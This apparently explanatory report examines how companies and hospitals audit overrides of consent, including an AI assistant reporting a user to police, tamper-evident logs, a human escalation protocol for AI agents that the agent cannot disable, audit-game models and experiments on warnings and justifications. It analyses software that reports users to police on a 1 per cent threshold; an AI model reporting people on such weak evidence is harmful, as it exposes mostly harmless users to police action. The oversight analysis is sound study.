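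The company can reconcile a tamper-evident log with duties to delete data by keeping Marta's passage in a separate file and putting only its hash in the log entry. If a regulator orders deletion, the company erases the file and the chain remains intact. Crosby and Wallach's tree also lets an operator remove old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it removed no others.

### Overrides that never reach the log

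None of these techniques would reveal a referral that Jonas sent from his private email, because the codes would still match and the auditors would still agree on the root. Numbering the entries would not help either, since an override that nobody logged leaves no gap in the numbers.

Crosby and Wallach list unlogged activity among the things a malicious insider might attempt, but their method guarantees only that nobody can secretly hide or change an event once it has been logged correctly. Activity can also go unlogged without malice, for example when a developer builds a new tool and forgets to connect it to the log. Activity in an FBI search tool went unlogged.

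Certificate Transparency encourages complete logging by making unlogged certificates useless. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate from a certification authority, and a careless authority might issue one to an impostor. When an authority submits a certificate to a public log, the log's operator returns a signed timestamp. Browsers can refuse any certificate without this timestamp. The timestamp records only the operator's promise to add the certificate to the log, but anyone holding it can demand proof of inclusion and expose an operator who breaks that promise.

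The same approach would suit one machine overriding another. For example, a phone could be set to obey a remote unlocking command only if it came with a valid receipt from the log. The approach suits Marta's case less well. If Jonas phoned the police about an arson attack planned for tonight, they would listen to him even without a receipt, and they should.

For referrals, it is more practical to compare the company's log with another organization's records. If the police count 46 referrals from a company in a year and its log has 40, at least six are missing from the log. This works only if the police keep a separate count that doesn't rely on the company's figures.

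Another approach is to log every use of the data, so that the system records an override even if nobody recognises it as one. *Adaptive Consent in Crisis AI* (Javed, Mussiraliyeva and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for information that emergency services and hospitals collect in a crisis. Each record carries a tag listing the purposes, time limits and crisis phases the person agreed to. Software checks the tag whenever someone tries to retrieve the record, share it or train a model on it. Each access creates a log entry with the consent status, purpose, system version and user's identity.

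A person who gave her medical history to an ambulance dispatcher during a flood could then find out whether anybody used it a year later to train a planning model. If she withdrew consent, the system would block future training and retrieval. Javed and colleagues concede that removing her influence from a model already trained on the record would be much harder. They also warn that consent conditions may be lost when data passes to another organisation, and that shortcuts teams take in an emergency tend to become permanent.

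According to the abstract, Adaptive Consent can cut the risk of data misuse by up to 40 per cent. The paper reports no experiment behind this figure and does not define the risk or name a baseline, so the figure is not evidence that the logging works. The paper's sample code filters records by purpose and phase but has no step that writes a log entry, so it shows more about how such a system would enforce consent than about how it would keep a complete log.

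### Making an override impossible without a public trace

*Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) describes how a key for reading end-to-end encrypted messages can be made to depend on an audit record. Normally, only the sender and recipient can read such messages. Governments have often proposed that an authority hold a spare key for use with a warrant, but a corrupt official or foreign spy who copied that key could read messages without leaving any sign. Kaptchuk's plain-language account, *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors*, describes the aim as a master key that is mathematically unusable until an audit trail exists.

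Before the system starts, its designers fix several public rules. For a warrant w, the policy rule p(w) equals 1 if society permits warrants of that kind; a society might, for example, permit only warrants that name an individual. The transparency rule t(w) determines what the public learns about the warrant. The scope rule θ(w, m) equals 1 if a message with details m, such as its sender and date, falls under the warrant.

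The police first ask a judge to approve a warrant w. They then activate it by posting t(w) and a proof that p(w) = 1 on a public ledger, which everyone can read and nobody can alter undetected. They can decrypt messages only after this step, and only those for which θ(w, m) = 1. A corrupt judge could approve a bad warrant, but its use would still appear on the ledger.

This is much easier to build for future messages than for past ones. For future messages, the sender's app fetches the latest postings from the ledger and encrypts each message twice. The recipient can open one copy in the usual way. The police can read the other only if they had already activated a warrant that covers the message, and otherwise they learn nothing from it.

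Police often want messages that people sent before anyone suspected them. The app would then have to encrypt each message so that proof of a later posting on the ledger could unlock it. This requires extractable witness encryption, in which the solution to a stated problem serves as the key. Cryptographers have candidate schemes for certain kinds of problem, but one that works for all kinds is unlikely to exist. Green and colleagues proved that any system of their type for past messages would yield an extractable witness encryption scheme for a related kind of problem, so a cleverer design cannot avoid the difficulty. They suggest that access to past messages may be inherently open to abuse.

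Even the easier version relies on substantial assumptions. Someone trustworthy must set up the system, the ledger must be secure, and people must use apps that follow the protocol. A determined criminal could first encrypt messages with another program. Green and colleagues distinguish resisting abuse from making it impossible, and say they are not proposing their techniques for real-world deployment. How much the trace reveals depends on the transparency rule. If t(w) discloses only that the police activated a warrant, the public can count warrants but can't judge the grounds for them.

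The design works by withholding readable text, so it could not protect Marta. Her company already has that text because the assistant needs it to answer her. The design would better suit an encrypted phone or a locked medical file, though a doctor with an unconscious patient would need a faster process than going to a judge.

### An escalation path

A record of who approved an override is worth more if the system could not have acted before that person answered. Sato (2026), in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, describes in detail how software might enforce that wait. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. It is not an adopted standard, and it expires in March 2027. Sato restored several sections, including the rules on time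 limits, that an earlier version had replaced with placeholders.

The draft covers any point where an AI agent needs a human decision, including some that involve consent. In one example, a hotel's booking agent tries to open a returning guest's preferences after her consent has expired. The system blocks the agent and asks the guest to renew her consent. When there is time to ask and no danger in asking, this is better than an override because the affected person decides for herself.

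Nobody can safely ask Marta, so suppose the company used Sato's design for the duty manager's approval. A controller, separate from the assistant, puts the case into a pending state and rejects every action that would change anything in it. The assistant may still read information and plan, but it cannot switch the controller off.

The controller sends a request to the first person on a list that the company drew up beforehand. The list might name the duty manager, then her deputy, then a director on call. If the controller cannot deliver the message, it tries the next person at once. Otherwise the manager has a fixed time to answer, which must be at least 60 seconds. If she does not answer in time, the controller must notify the deputy within 30 seconds.

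With 20 minutes for each person, the list runs out after about an hour. Each person may also ask once for up to 20 more minutes, which could extend the wait to just over two hours. That is acceptable for a threat about Friday night but may be too long for one about this evening.

An answer from any one person on Sato's list is enough to decide the matter. A company that wants two people to agree, as with Jonas and the manager, has to build the second approval separately.

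The manager may approve the referral, approve it with conditions, order a different action, end the session or ask for more time. Her approval does not override the company's written rules, so if a rule forbids sending medical details, the controller still blocks them. Her signature on the decision covers the case number but not the exact content of the referral, so anyone who later relies on it must also check the controller's signature on the original request. Otherwise, an approval to send one passage could be taken as approval to send eight months of messages.

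The controller logs the trigger, each notification, the decision and the end of the pending state, in that order. Nothing in the case may change between the trigger and the end of the pending state, so an auditor can find a premature referral by checking the order of the entries. The controller also logs missed deadlines and rejected decisions.

Verifying that the manager thought about the case is harder. Where the draft requires a written reason, the controller checks only that the field is filled in. Sato gives a hypothetical example of a purchasing manager who approves 40 requests, spending 45 seconds on each at first and under 3 seconds by the end. The controller then blocks further approvals for 30 minutes. Sato reports no test of this, and how well reviewers read what they are shown is a separate question. The draft leaves the difference between genuine and nominal oversight to a future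 document.

### When nobody answers

The company has to decide in advance what happens if the manager, her deputy and the director all fail to respond. Sato requires the choice to be part of the configuration so that nobody can pick a convenient answer when it happens. If nobody on the list responds, the controller may only suspend the case or end the session, and it suspends by default. Earlier in the process, when one person misses a deadline, silence can count as approval, but only for less important actions. This does not apply where a written policy called for a human decision, and the action must still comply with the other rules.

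If the system blocks by default, an unanswered request about Marta leads to no referral, and the landlord bears the risk that nobody is on duty. If it proceeds by default, silence counts as approval, and Marta bears that risk. Suppose one flag in 50 is a real emergency and 50 requests go unanswered in a year. A system that proceeds would report one dangerous person and 49 harmless ones to the police, while a system that blocks would report none. Someone who thinks preventing a fatal fire outweighs 49 frightening police visits might accept proceeding by default, but probably not if only one flag in 5,000 were real.

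The default also affects how the company behaves. If the system proceeds when nobody answers, the company can save money on night staff and still make its referrals, so the approval step may gradually disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. If the system blocks, managers can avoid an awkward decision by ignoring the request. An auditor should therefore check what share of requests went unanswered, whichever default the company chooses.

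Blocking also allows sabotage, because anyone who can trigger escalations repeatedly can keep a case frozen. Sato requires limits on how often an agent may trigger them.

The best default depends heavily on whether somebody can undo the action. It makes sense to block a police referral while the system continues with steps that don't harm Marta, such as calling more managers and preparing the passage for a quick decision. But the system could lock a phone at once and set the lock to expire after two hours unless a person approves it.

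## What models of auditing predict

An auditor rarely has time to check every override in a log. Economists and computer scientists have modelled how much checking it takes to discourage misuse, and which entries an organisation should check first. Similar arithmetic applies to software. Although punishment does not deter it, a company can adjust how readily it acts. The results are all predictions, since even the models that use real hospital logs simulate the people who misuse the records.

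### When misuse pays

Suppose a hospital clerk called Karl can open locked files in an emergency and is tempted to open one out of curiosity. In the simplest model, he compares his gain with the punishment he can expect. Misuse pays unless

(chance of review) × (chance that the reviewer recognises misuse) × (sanction) > gain

Suppose that Karl would gain 1 from satisfying his curiosity and lose 20 if sanctioned, and that reviewers recognise half of the misuse they see. If the hospital reviews 5 per cent of overrides, his expected loss is 0.05 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.5, so he gains on balance from misuse. At 15 per cent, his expected loss is 1.5, which exceeds the gain. The two are equal at 10 per cent.

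A hospital can review fewer overrides if its reviewers recognise misuse more often. If they recognised 90 per cent of the misuse they reviewed, reviewing 6 per cent of overrides would be enough, because 0.06 × 0.9 × 20 = 1.08. Written justifications might help them recognise it, since they can compare Karl's stated reason with the patient's file. But if any of the three factors is zero, the expected penalty is also zero, so a hospital that never disciplines anybody could review every override without deterring Karl.

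The hospital might prefer to review fewer overrides and punish more harshly. With a sanction of 200, it would need to review only slightly more than 1 per cent of them. But harsh punishment has drawbacks that the simple inequality leaves out.

### Audit games

*Audit Games*, by Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), includes those costs. It extends the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime and punishment by adding an offender who studies the auditor's plans. The game has two players, a defender such as a hospital and an adversary such as Karl. There are several targets, such as patients' files, and the hospital can check only one. The hospital moves first, committing to a probability of checking each file and to a level of punishment. Karl learns both and misuses whichever file he expects to gain most from. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game. Blocki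 and colleagues assume that Karl knows the probabilities because a safeguard should work even when everybody knows how it operates.

An invented example shows why the hospital should choose at random which file to check. A celebrity's file is worth 3 to Karl and a neighbour's is worth 1. The sanction is 4, and a check always reveals misuse. If the hospital always checks the celebrity's file, Karl opens the neighbour's and gains 1. If it checks the celebrity's file 60 per cent of the time and the neighbour's 40 per cent, his expected gain is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.2 from opening the celebrity's file and 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1 from opening the neighbour's, so he opens neither.

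Random checks don't help if the sanction is too low. With a sanction of 1, the hospital would have to check the celebrity's file more than 75 per cent of the time and the neighbour's more than 50 per cent, which is impossible with one check. The lowest sanction that can protect both files is about 1.73, and it works only if the hospital checks the celebrity's file very close to 63 per cent of the time and the neighbour's the other 37 per cent.

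A hospital has reason to look for that minimum because, in the model, a high level of punishment harms the hospital whether or not anybody is caught, since fear makes it a worse place to work. The main result is a method for calculating a nearly optimal mixture of checks and punishment in a reasonable time, even with many files. The calculation is difficult because the hospital's outcome may improve, worsen and improve again as punishment rises, so the hospital can't find the best level by raising punishment until the outcome stops improving. The result was proved mathematically but not tested on logs or people.

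*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the game to several auditors who may each check only certain targets, as when managers check only their own staff. In tests on randomly generated payoffs with 200 targets and 100 auditors, a mathematical shortcut cut the computing time from 234 minutes to 81. The faster computation makes the method more practical, but it is not evidence that auditing this way would reduce misuse of files.

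*Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives* (Zhao and Johnson, 2010) presents a model closer to break-glass access. Employees can raise their own level of access when they need to, and the firm uses audits and incentives to align their self-interest with its profits. But a firm that maximises profit considers a patient's refusal only as far as ignoring it costs the firm money. Outside pressure could change this. *Audit mechanisms for provable risk management and accountable data governance* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2012) considers government audits as one way to encourage organisations to govern data more accountably.

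### Which alerts to check first

Audit games assume a fixed set of targets. According to *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019), this assumption doesn't suit alert checking, because nobody can predict how many false alerts will arrive.

*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center opened patients' records about 1.8 million times on a working day, triggering more than 30,000 alerts for possible snooping, most of them false. Checking them all would take 600 reviewers, each handling 50 a day. If there were only one reviewer and she chose 50 at random, each alert would have a 1 in 600 chance of review. If she had a one-half chance of recognizing a violation she reviewed, the sanction would have to be 1,200 times the gain to deter Karl.

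Yan and colleagues modelled an auditor who sorts alerts by type, such as an employee opening the file of a neighbour or of someone who shares their surname. She chooses the order in which to check the types, varying it at random so that staff cannot predict it, and sets a time limit for each. The researchers estimated the normal flow of alerts from 28 working days of Vanderbilt logs, using seven types that together averaged about 420 alerts a day. In the model, fifty employees, all assumed to be willing to snoop, chose among fifty patients' files.

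An auditor who checked 90 alerts a day, less than a quarter of the total, deterred every simulated snooper. Always starting with the most serious type of alert worked poorly, because the snoopers could tell which files the auditor would not reach. A company that reviews only its police referrals and never its locked accounts could have the same problem.

The figure of 90 is not a staffing target, because Yan and colleagues chose the gains and penalties ad hoc and say it is unclear how much the results depend on those choices. They also assumed that employees know the audit policy and are completely rational in responding to it.

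### Warning people before they act

A system can also deter more snooping with limited audits by warning some people that it may check them. In *To Warn or Not to Warn*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019) work out when it should do so. For an alert about a shared surname, they assume that an employee gains 400 from unaudited snooping and loses 2,000 if audited. Auditing one in six of these alerts reduces the expected gain to zero. If the hospital can audit only one in ten, Karl's expected gain is 0.9 × 400 − 0.1 × 2,000 = 160, so he snoops.

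Now suppose the system warns a random 60 per cent of the people who trigger this alert and reserves all its audits for them. The chance of an audit after a warning is one in six, so Karl, if warned, has nothing to gain by continuing and stops. The hospital plans no more audits than before, yet it prevents 60 per cent of the snooping. The other 40 per cent of people see no warning and face no audit, so the log no longer deters them from snooping in patients' files.

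Karl could exploit this by quitting whenever he saw a warning and trying again until none appeared. Yan and colleagues hold back part of the audit budget to investigate people who do this. They also adjust the calculation towards the end of the day, when a snooper might expect the auditor to have used up her budget.

Warnings may lead honest staff to abandon legitimate requests. The model assumes that 18.6 per cent of them will, the rate at which warned users quit in Vanderbilt's logs, though experiments give a better idea of how warnings affect staff. With a small penalty for each lost request, the auditor's modelled payoff improved by 16 per cent with 30 audits a day and by 77 per cent with 70. When the penalty was ten times as large, the improvement with 30 audits was only 7 per cent.

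These percentages measure a payoff based on an expert's valuations, so a 77 per cent improvement does not mean 77 per cent less snooping. Yan and colleagues ran the model on 15 days of real alerts with a single, perfectly rational simulated snooper. They did not test the optimised warnings on staff.

### Software and its threshold

Suppose Marta's company removed Jonas and let the software report threats by itself. The company would bear any fine or loss of reputation, and it would decide how probable a threat must be before the software reports it.

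Let p be the software's estimate of the probability that an emergency is real. W is the cost to the company of a wrongful override and L is its cost of a missed emergency. Overriding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and holding back has an expected cost of p × L. A company that wants to minimise its losses will therefore have the software override when

p > W / (W + L)

If W is 1 and L is 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. The software would report a user even when there was a 98 per cent chance that she was harmless. This would happen even if the software worked as designed and nobody meant her harm, because a missed emergency is so much worse for the company than a false report.

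Audits can change this by making wrongful overrides more expensive. If the company expects an average penalty of 9 for each one, W rises to 10 and the threshold to 10/110, or about 9 per cent. If auditors review 15 per cent of overrides and recognise half of the wrongful ones they review, the same multiplication as in Karl's case shows that a regulator would have to set the fine at 120 to produce an expected penalty of 9.

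Blame for missed emergencies has the opposite effect. If the company expects to lose a further 900 whenever it misses one, perhaps because of public pressure after an attack, L rises to 1,000. The threshold falls back to 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent, which cancels the effect of the audit penalty. This imbalance is quite likely in practice, because a missed attack may be on the news, while a needless police visit may be known only to the user and the police.

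A higher threshold isn't always better. The penalty of 9 makes sense if a wrongful report causes harm worth 10, of which the company would otherwise bear only 1. A penalty of 99 would raise the threshold to 50 per cent, so the software would ignore a message with a 40 per cent chance of preceding a fatal fire. If the company's rule requires strong evidence of an imminent threat, the software should follow the rule even when a lower threshold would cost the company less.

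Software is easier to supervise than staff in one respect. An auditor can read the software's threshold in the log, though she cannot read Karl's private calculation, and changing that threshold affects every later case. However, the formula works only if the probabilities are accurate. If the software assigns a probability of 10 per cent to messages of which only 1 per cent are real threats, raising the threshold from 1 to 9 per cent would not stop any of those reports. A language model may also decide whether to report a message without calculating a probability, in which case the formula describes what the company wants but perhaps not what the model does.

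### Rare emergencies and the reviewer's workload

Even accurate software produces mostly false alarms when real emergencies are rare. Suppose the assistant has one million users, and 100 of them have a real emergency in a given month. The software correctly flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 999,900 users, or about 1,000 people. Of the roughly 1,090 flagged cases, about 8 per cent are real.

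The share depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on how many emergencies the software detects:

| Assumption | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Software detects every emergency | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Only 10 real emergencies in the month | 9 | 1,000 | 1% |

If the company knew only that the software had flagged these cases, it would have to treat them all alike. With a threshold of 1 per cent, it would report all 1,090 people to the police, about 1,000 of them needlessly, and with a threshold of 9 per cent it would report nobody and miss all 100 emergencies. A human reviewer helps because she can read the conversations and tell some of the cases apart.

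A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day needs 22 working days for 1,090, so one person could just keep up. She would have less than ten minutes for each case and would see about four real emergencies a day. If she approved 90 per cent of the real cases and 5 per cent of the false ones, the company would make 81 justified reports and 50 needless ones. The share of reports that were justified would rise from 8 to 62 per cent, but she would reject nine real emergencies, and the software would have missed another ten.

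The workload also depends on whether the false-alarm rate applies to users or messages. The example assumes that the software wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of users in a month. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of messages and each user sent 300 a month, there would be about 300,000 false alarms, enough to occupy more than 270 full-time reviewers. A company with one reviewer would have to leave most of them unread or spend only a couple of seconds on each. Even when the monthly total is manageable, delays can be dangerous, because a threat to act that night cannot wait until a reviewer has read 50 other cases.

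### Where the assumptions fail

The models treat the gain from misuse as known, but it varies between people. A 15 per cent review rate, with an expected penalty of 1.5, deters Karl when he is curious about a neighbour, but not when he is fighting for custody of his children and the file is worth 10 to him. A hospital that sets its review rate for the average employee may therefore deter trivial misuse but not the most harmful cases.

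People also don't calculate like the employees in these games. Karl probably doesn't know the review rate, and he responds to what he believes it is. If he thinks the hospital checks everything, he may behave well even if the rate is only 1 per cent, at least until a colleague gets away with something. A nurse who opens locked files out of habit, or who misunderstands the rule, makes no calculation. Better training or a clearer screen may prevent more of this casual overuse than a larger penalty would.

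Reviewers also make mistakes. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) leaves noisy or partial verification as an open problem. This problem matters for overrides because a reviewer has to judge whether the facts met a condition such as "imminent". If the hospital reviews 15 per cent of overrides, wrongly punishes 2 per cent of the proper ones it reviews, and sets the sanction at 20, each proper override carries an expected penalty of 0.06. That is small, but a doctor may gain nothing personally from opening a file to help a stranger, so leaving it closed is safer for her.

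The damage from an incomplete log depends on who knows about the gap. If a fault loses a random 20 per cent of entries, a review rate of 15 per cent effectively becomes 12 per cent. Karl's expected penalty falls from 1.5 to 1.2, which is still more than he gains from misuse. If he knows that one old terminal creates no entries, he can use it with an expected penalty of zero, however many entries the auditor checks.

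Finally, somebody has to apply the sanction. If managers punish only half of the misuse that reviewers recognise, Karl's expected penalty at a 15 per cent review rate drops to 0.75, which is again less than he gains from misuse. A hospital short of surgeons may be reluctant to suspend one for misusing a file. If a regulator never collects the fines it publishes, a company has no financial reason to raise its software's threshold above 1 per cent.

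## Experiments on written reasons, warnings and human review

In experiments, doctors and hospital staff changed their behavior when they had to give a reason that colleagues could read, or when they learned that somebody had noticed them, even though nobody was punished during the studies. This suggests that employees are easier to influence than Karl in the deterrence inequality, who would ignore the safeguards at a hospital that disciplined nobody.

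The experiments on reasons and warnings all tested people, and software may respond differently. A language model will give a reason when required to, but it has no reputation among colleagues to protect. Research on human review is closer to the case of automated overrides, because a person accepts or rejects the software's suggested decision.

### A reason that colleagues can read

The best experiment on written reasons concerns antibiotics. Doctors often prescribe them for colds and bronchitis, which antibiotics rarely help. The doctor is in a similar position to Jonas. She can do something the guidelines reserve for certain cases, nobody stops her, and it is often the easiest way to end the visit. However, prescribing the drug doesn't override anyone's consent, and many patients ask for it.

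Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, studied 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. They randomised whole practices because doctors who work together share habits. For 18 months, each practice received none, some or all of three measures. The first was an on-screen list of alternative treatments. The second was "accountable justification", in which the software prompted doctors for a written reason whenever they ordered an antibiotic for an infection that did not call for one. Colleagues could see the reason in the patient's record, or see that the doctor had given none. The third was an email comparing each doctor's prescribing with that of the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics.

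Unnecessary prescribing fell by about 18 percentage points in the practices that required a reason and by 11 points in the control practices, so the requirement probably accounts for about 7 points of the drop. Comparison with colleagues accounted for about 5 points. The list of alternatives had no statistically significant effect.

The American Academy of Family Physicians' appraisal of the trial attributes the fall in the control practices to the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know they are being observed. It also notes that participants knew which measures they were receiving. If the Hawthorne effect explains much of the fall, being watched did more than having to write a reason, though the training all the doctors received may also have contributed.

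A smaller pilot of the same three measures, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, shows how easily a comparison without a control group could mislead. Prescribing for infections that never call for antibiotics fell from 24.7 per cent of visits in the year before the pilot to 5.2 per cent during it. A clinic that had introduced the justification prompt without a control group would have credited the prompt with this fall, but the pilot found no significant link between the fall and any of the three measures. With only about 3,000 visits a year, the pilot could easily have missed an effect of 7 percentage points, so it doesn't contradict the larger trial.

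### When the prompt disappears

Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, checked on the practices 12 months after the measures ended. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* gives these rates of inappropriate prescribing:

| Practices | When the measures ended | 12 months later |
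|---|---|---|
| Control | about 14% | about 12% |
| Written reason | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Comparison with colleagues | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The gap between the control practices and those that had required a reason shrank from about 8 points to about 2, so most of the benefit lasted only as long as the prompt did. Comparing doctors with their colleagues had a more lasting effect, with the gap shrinking from about 9 points to about 6. The comparison may have changed the doctors' idea of normal prescribing, whereas the prompt mainly made them stop and think about the order in front of them.

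Even the effect of feedback from colleagues fades after the feedback stops. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* examined 260,900 visits to 29 practices that combined a training session with such feedback. The prescribing rate was 35.2 per cent beforehand, 23.0 per cent during the programme and 28.9 per cent in the 14 months after the feedback stopped, so nearly half of the improvement was lost. The study compared periods rather than randomised groups, so other changes over those years may have affected the rates.

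If a company required written justifications during its first year of police referrals, found few bad ones and then dropped the requirement to save time, it could expect a similar relapse. Linder suggests that clinics keep the measures permanently because they cost little.

### Explaining before breaking the glass

The antibiotic trial could not separate the effect of thinking of a reason from the effect of letting colleagues read it. It also could not show whether a written reason works for emergency access to records. *Justifying Breaking the Glass* (Eargle, Vance and colleagues, 2012) proposes two laboratory experiments on that question but reports no results.

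In the first experiment, students would start an online survey that appeared to crash. The researchers would leave them alone for about 15 minutes, without their phones, at computers reserved for research. A student who tried to browse an unrelated website would see a warning that the site was off limits, with a button to go ahead anyway. Half the students would have to type a reason before they could use the button. If having to type a reason discouraged casual overuse of the button, that half would open fewer forbidden sites.

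The second experiment would reverse the situation by giving students an urgent task that a forbidden site would help them complete. The warning would say that administrators might review their visit. Eargle and colleagues expected students who could enter a reason to be more willing to continue, because they could defend themselves in advance. If that is right, a justification field could also reduce the opposite failure, in which a nurse does not open a locked file when her patient needs her to.

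Earlier research suggests that having to give reasons before deciding tends to change what people decide, while people who give reasons afterwards tend to look for support for what they have already done. This is a reason to have Jonas write his justification before he sends anything to the police. It also means an auditor should be more sceptical of reasons staff entered after an urgent override.

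### Drug warnings and the cost of a hard stop

Hospital ordering software warns doctors when they prescribe two drugs that may interact dangerously. Doctors call dismissing such a warning an "override", though nobody's consent is at issue. The warnings are still useful evidence of what happens to a safeguard that interrupts people many times a day.

According to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary from an American federal health agency, extensive research has found that clinicians ignore many of these warnings, especially those they consider unimportant. Requiring a reason does not necessarily help, because a hurried doctor can pick the first item on a menu or type "aware", which completes the log without giving a reviewer any useful information. The antibiotic prompt had two advantages over such a requirement.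 It appeared only when an order went against the guidelines, and colleagues could see an evasive answer.

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested whether doctors heed a warning more often when they must respond to it. The warnings concerned prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with painkillers such as ibuprofen, which raise the risk of bleeding. Some doctors saw an ordinary warning, while others had to respond to theirs. Both groups dropped the order after only about a quarter of the warnings, so requiring a response showed no benefit.

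In a separate trial, Strom's team tested a much stricter measure, a "nearly hard stop". They randomised 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals who might prescribe warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect. In one group, the software blocked the combination, and a doctor who still wanted it usually had to phone the pharmacy. In the other, a pharmacist phoned the doctor to express concern, as was usual practice.

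Doctors in the blocked group left the order cancelled for at least ten minutes after 57.2 per cent of alerts (111 of 194), compared with 13.5 per cent (20 of 148) in the other group. But Penn Medicine reports that the university's review board halted the trial after six months because four patients had not received one of the drugs when they needed it, though none came to harm.

The trial counted every cancelled order as a success, whether or not the patient needed both drugs. At the control group's rate, doctors in the blocked group would have cancelled about 26 orders, so the block led to about 85 additional cancellations, with one known delay in treatment for roughly every 21 of them. The benefit might outweigh these delays if the combination is usually dangerous. However, the main outcome measure would have shown only improvement, and the delays were discovered only because the review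 board paid attention to individual patients.

A company that required a director to approve every police referral by phone could make the same mistake. Referrals would probably fall sharply, and the log would look excellent whether the missing referrals concerned people writing fiction or people committing arson.

### A warning the same night

A hospital can also leave staff free to open files and email them a warning soon after it detects unauthorised access. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, tested this at a large American academic medical centre. The staff, like Karl, decided for themselves to open files, and the software only detected the access.

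Between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened the records of patients they were not treating, without permission. On the night they were flagged, 219 of them received an email explaining that the system had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related purpose and that this violated the patient's privacy, while the other 225 were not contacted.

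Only 4 of the employees who received the email (2 per cent) opened a record without authority again before the end of July. Of those who were not sent it, 90 (40 per cent) did so, 326 times in all. The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, though staff who received the email had good reason to expect to be disciplined.

The difference is far too large to be chance, but it is unclear whether the researchers formed the two groups at random. The paper's title calls the trial non-randomised, while its text says the employees who received the email were randomly selected. MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, a copy of the registry entry, also calls the trial randomised. If somebody at the hospital chose whom to warn, they may have picked people who were less likely to offend again. The paper also describes its statistical test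 carelessly, referring to the Medicaid costs of non-profit and for-profit hospitals, which have nothing to do with this trial.

One of the three authors, Culbertson, also has a financial interest. The *JAMA Network Open* article identifies Culbertson as chief executive and co-founder of Protenus, the trial's sponsor, which sells software that monitors access to patient records. A second hospital with no stake in the product should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the figure of 95 per cent effectiveness, though the financial interest doesn't make the result wrong.

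The emails also prevented only a narrow kind of misuse. Among employees who received no email, 313 of the 326 repeat visits were to the same patient's file as before, so the emails mostly stopped people from reopening a file they had already seen, perhaps a relative's or a former partner's. They came too late to prevent the first look. The trial could not show whether the emails deterred employees who had never snooped, and it could not detect employees who responded to an email by asking a colleague to look instead.

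For Jonas, the equivalent would be a message on Tuesday night telling him that his referral did not seem to meet the rule. The message might well prevent the next bad referral, but the police would already have Marta's name.

### Photographs, logs and expected audits

Staff may also behave better if they see an on-screen reminder of the log before they act. Two experiments tested this by asking people what they would do in invented situations, but stated intentions predict behaviour poorly when the honest answer is embarrassing.

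In *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems* (Vance, Lowry and Eggett, 2013), students read about an employee of an imaginary organisation. The descriptions varied in whether the system identified the employee, logged his actions, exposed them to audit and showed that other people were online. All four features lowered the students' stated willingness to break the access rules. Logging had the largest effect and the presence of others the smallest.

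Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2015), in *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts*, showed employees mock-ups of screens from a real university records system with more than 300 daily users. Some screens displayed the employee's own staff photograph or indicated that the system was recording their actions. The employees then read a scenario and estimated the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, that they would do what the character did. In one scenario, Ethan looks up the grades of a student he knew from high school because he is curious. In another, Tom gives a woman her husband's transcript so she can meet an application deadline.

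All four features again lowered the employees' intentions, though most answers were already close to the bottom of the scale. The most useful result concerns the combination of logging and expected review. When Vance and colleagues allowed the features to reinforce each other in their statistical model, a reminder of monitoring and an expectation of evaluation had a significant effect together, but neither did alone. This is plausible, since a log deters only people who expect somebody to read it, but the analysis was exploratory and needs repeating.

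The employees were most willing to break the rules in a scenario where an administrative assistant gives a professor the ages and average grades of students who took part in his research. The law required the students' permission, but the request looks like ordinary work, and the university's own expert had said that staff often misunderstood the rule. The scenario raised intentions to break the rules several times more than any screen feature lowered them. A photograph in the corner of the screen is unlikely to stop an employee who doesn't realise that she needs consent. She needs a clear instruction when she opens the record.

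Vance and colleagues attribute their results to accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to another person, which they say can restrain people even without a sanction. A survey of hospital staff in Taiwan, *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, is broadly consistent with this explanation. Employees' intention to comply depended less on how certain they thought punishment was when they thought the hospital monitored them more closely. The survey measured intentions in a convenience sample at a single medical centre, so it can't establish that monitoring replaces punishment.

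### Reviewers who see the software's answer first

The discussion so far has treated the person as someone who might misuse a power. But when a company puts Jonas between its software and the police, it relies on him to catch the software's mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, collected research on this task in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Most of the examples come from medicine, welfare and policing, and none concerns a chatbot company's referrals.

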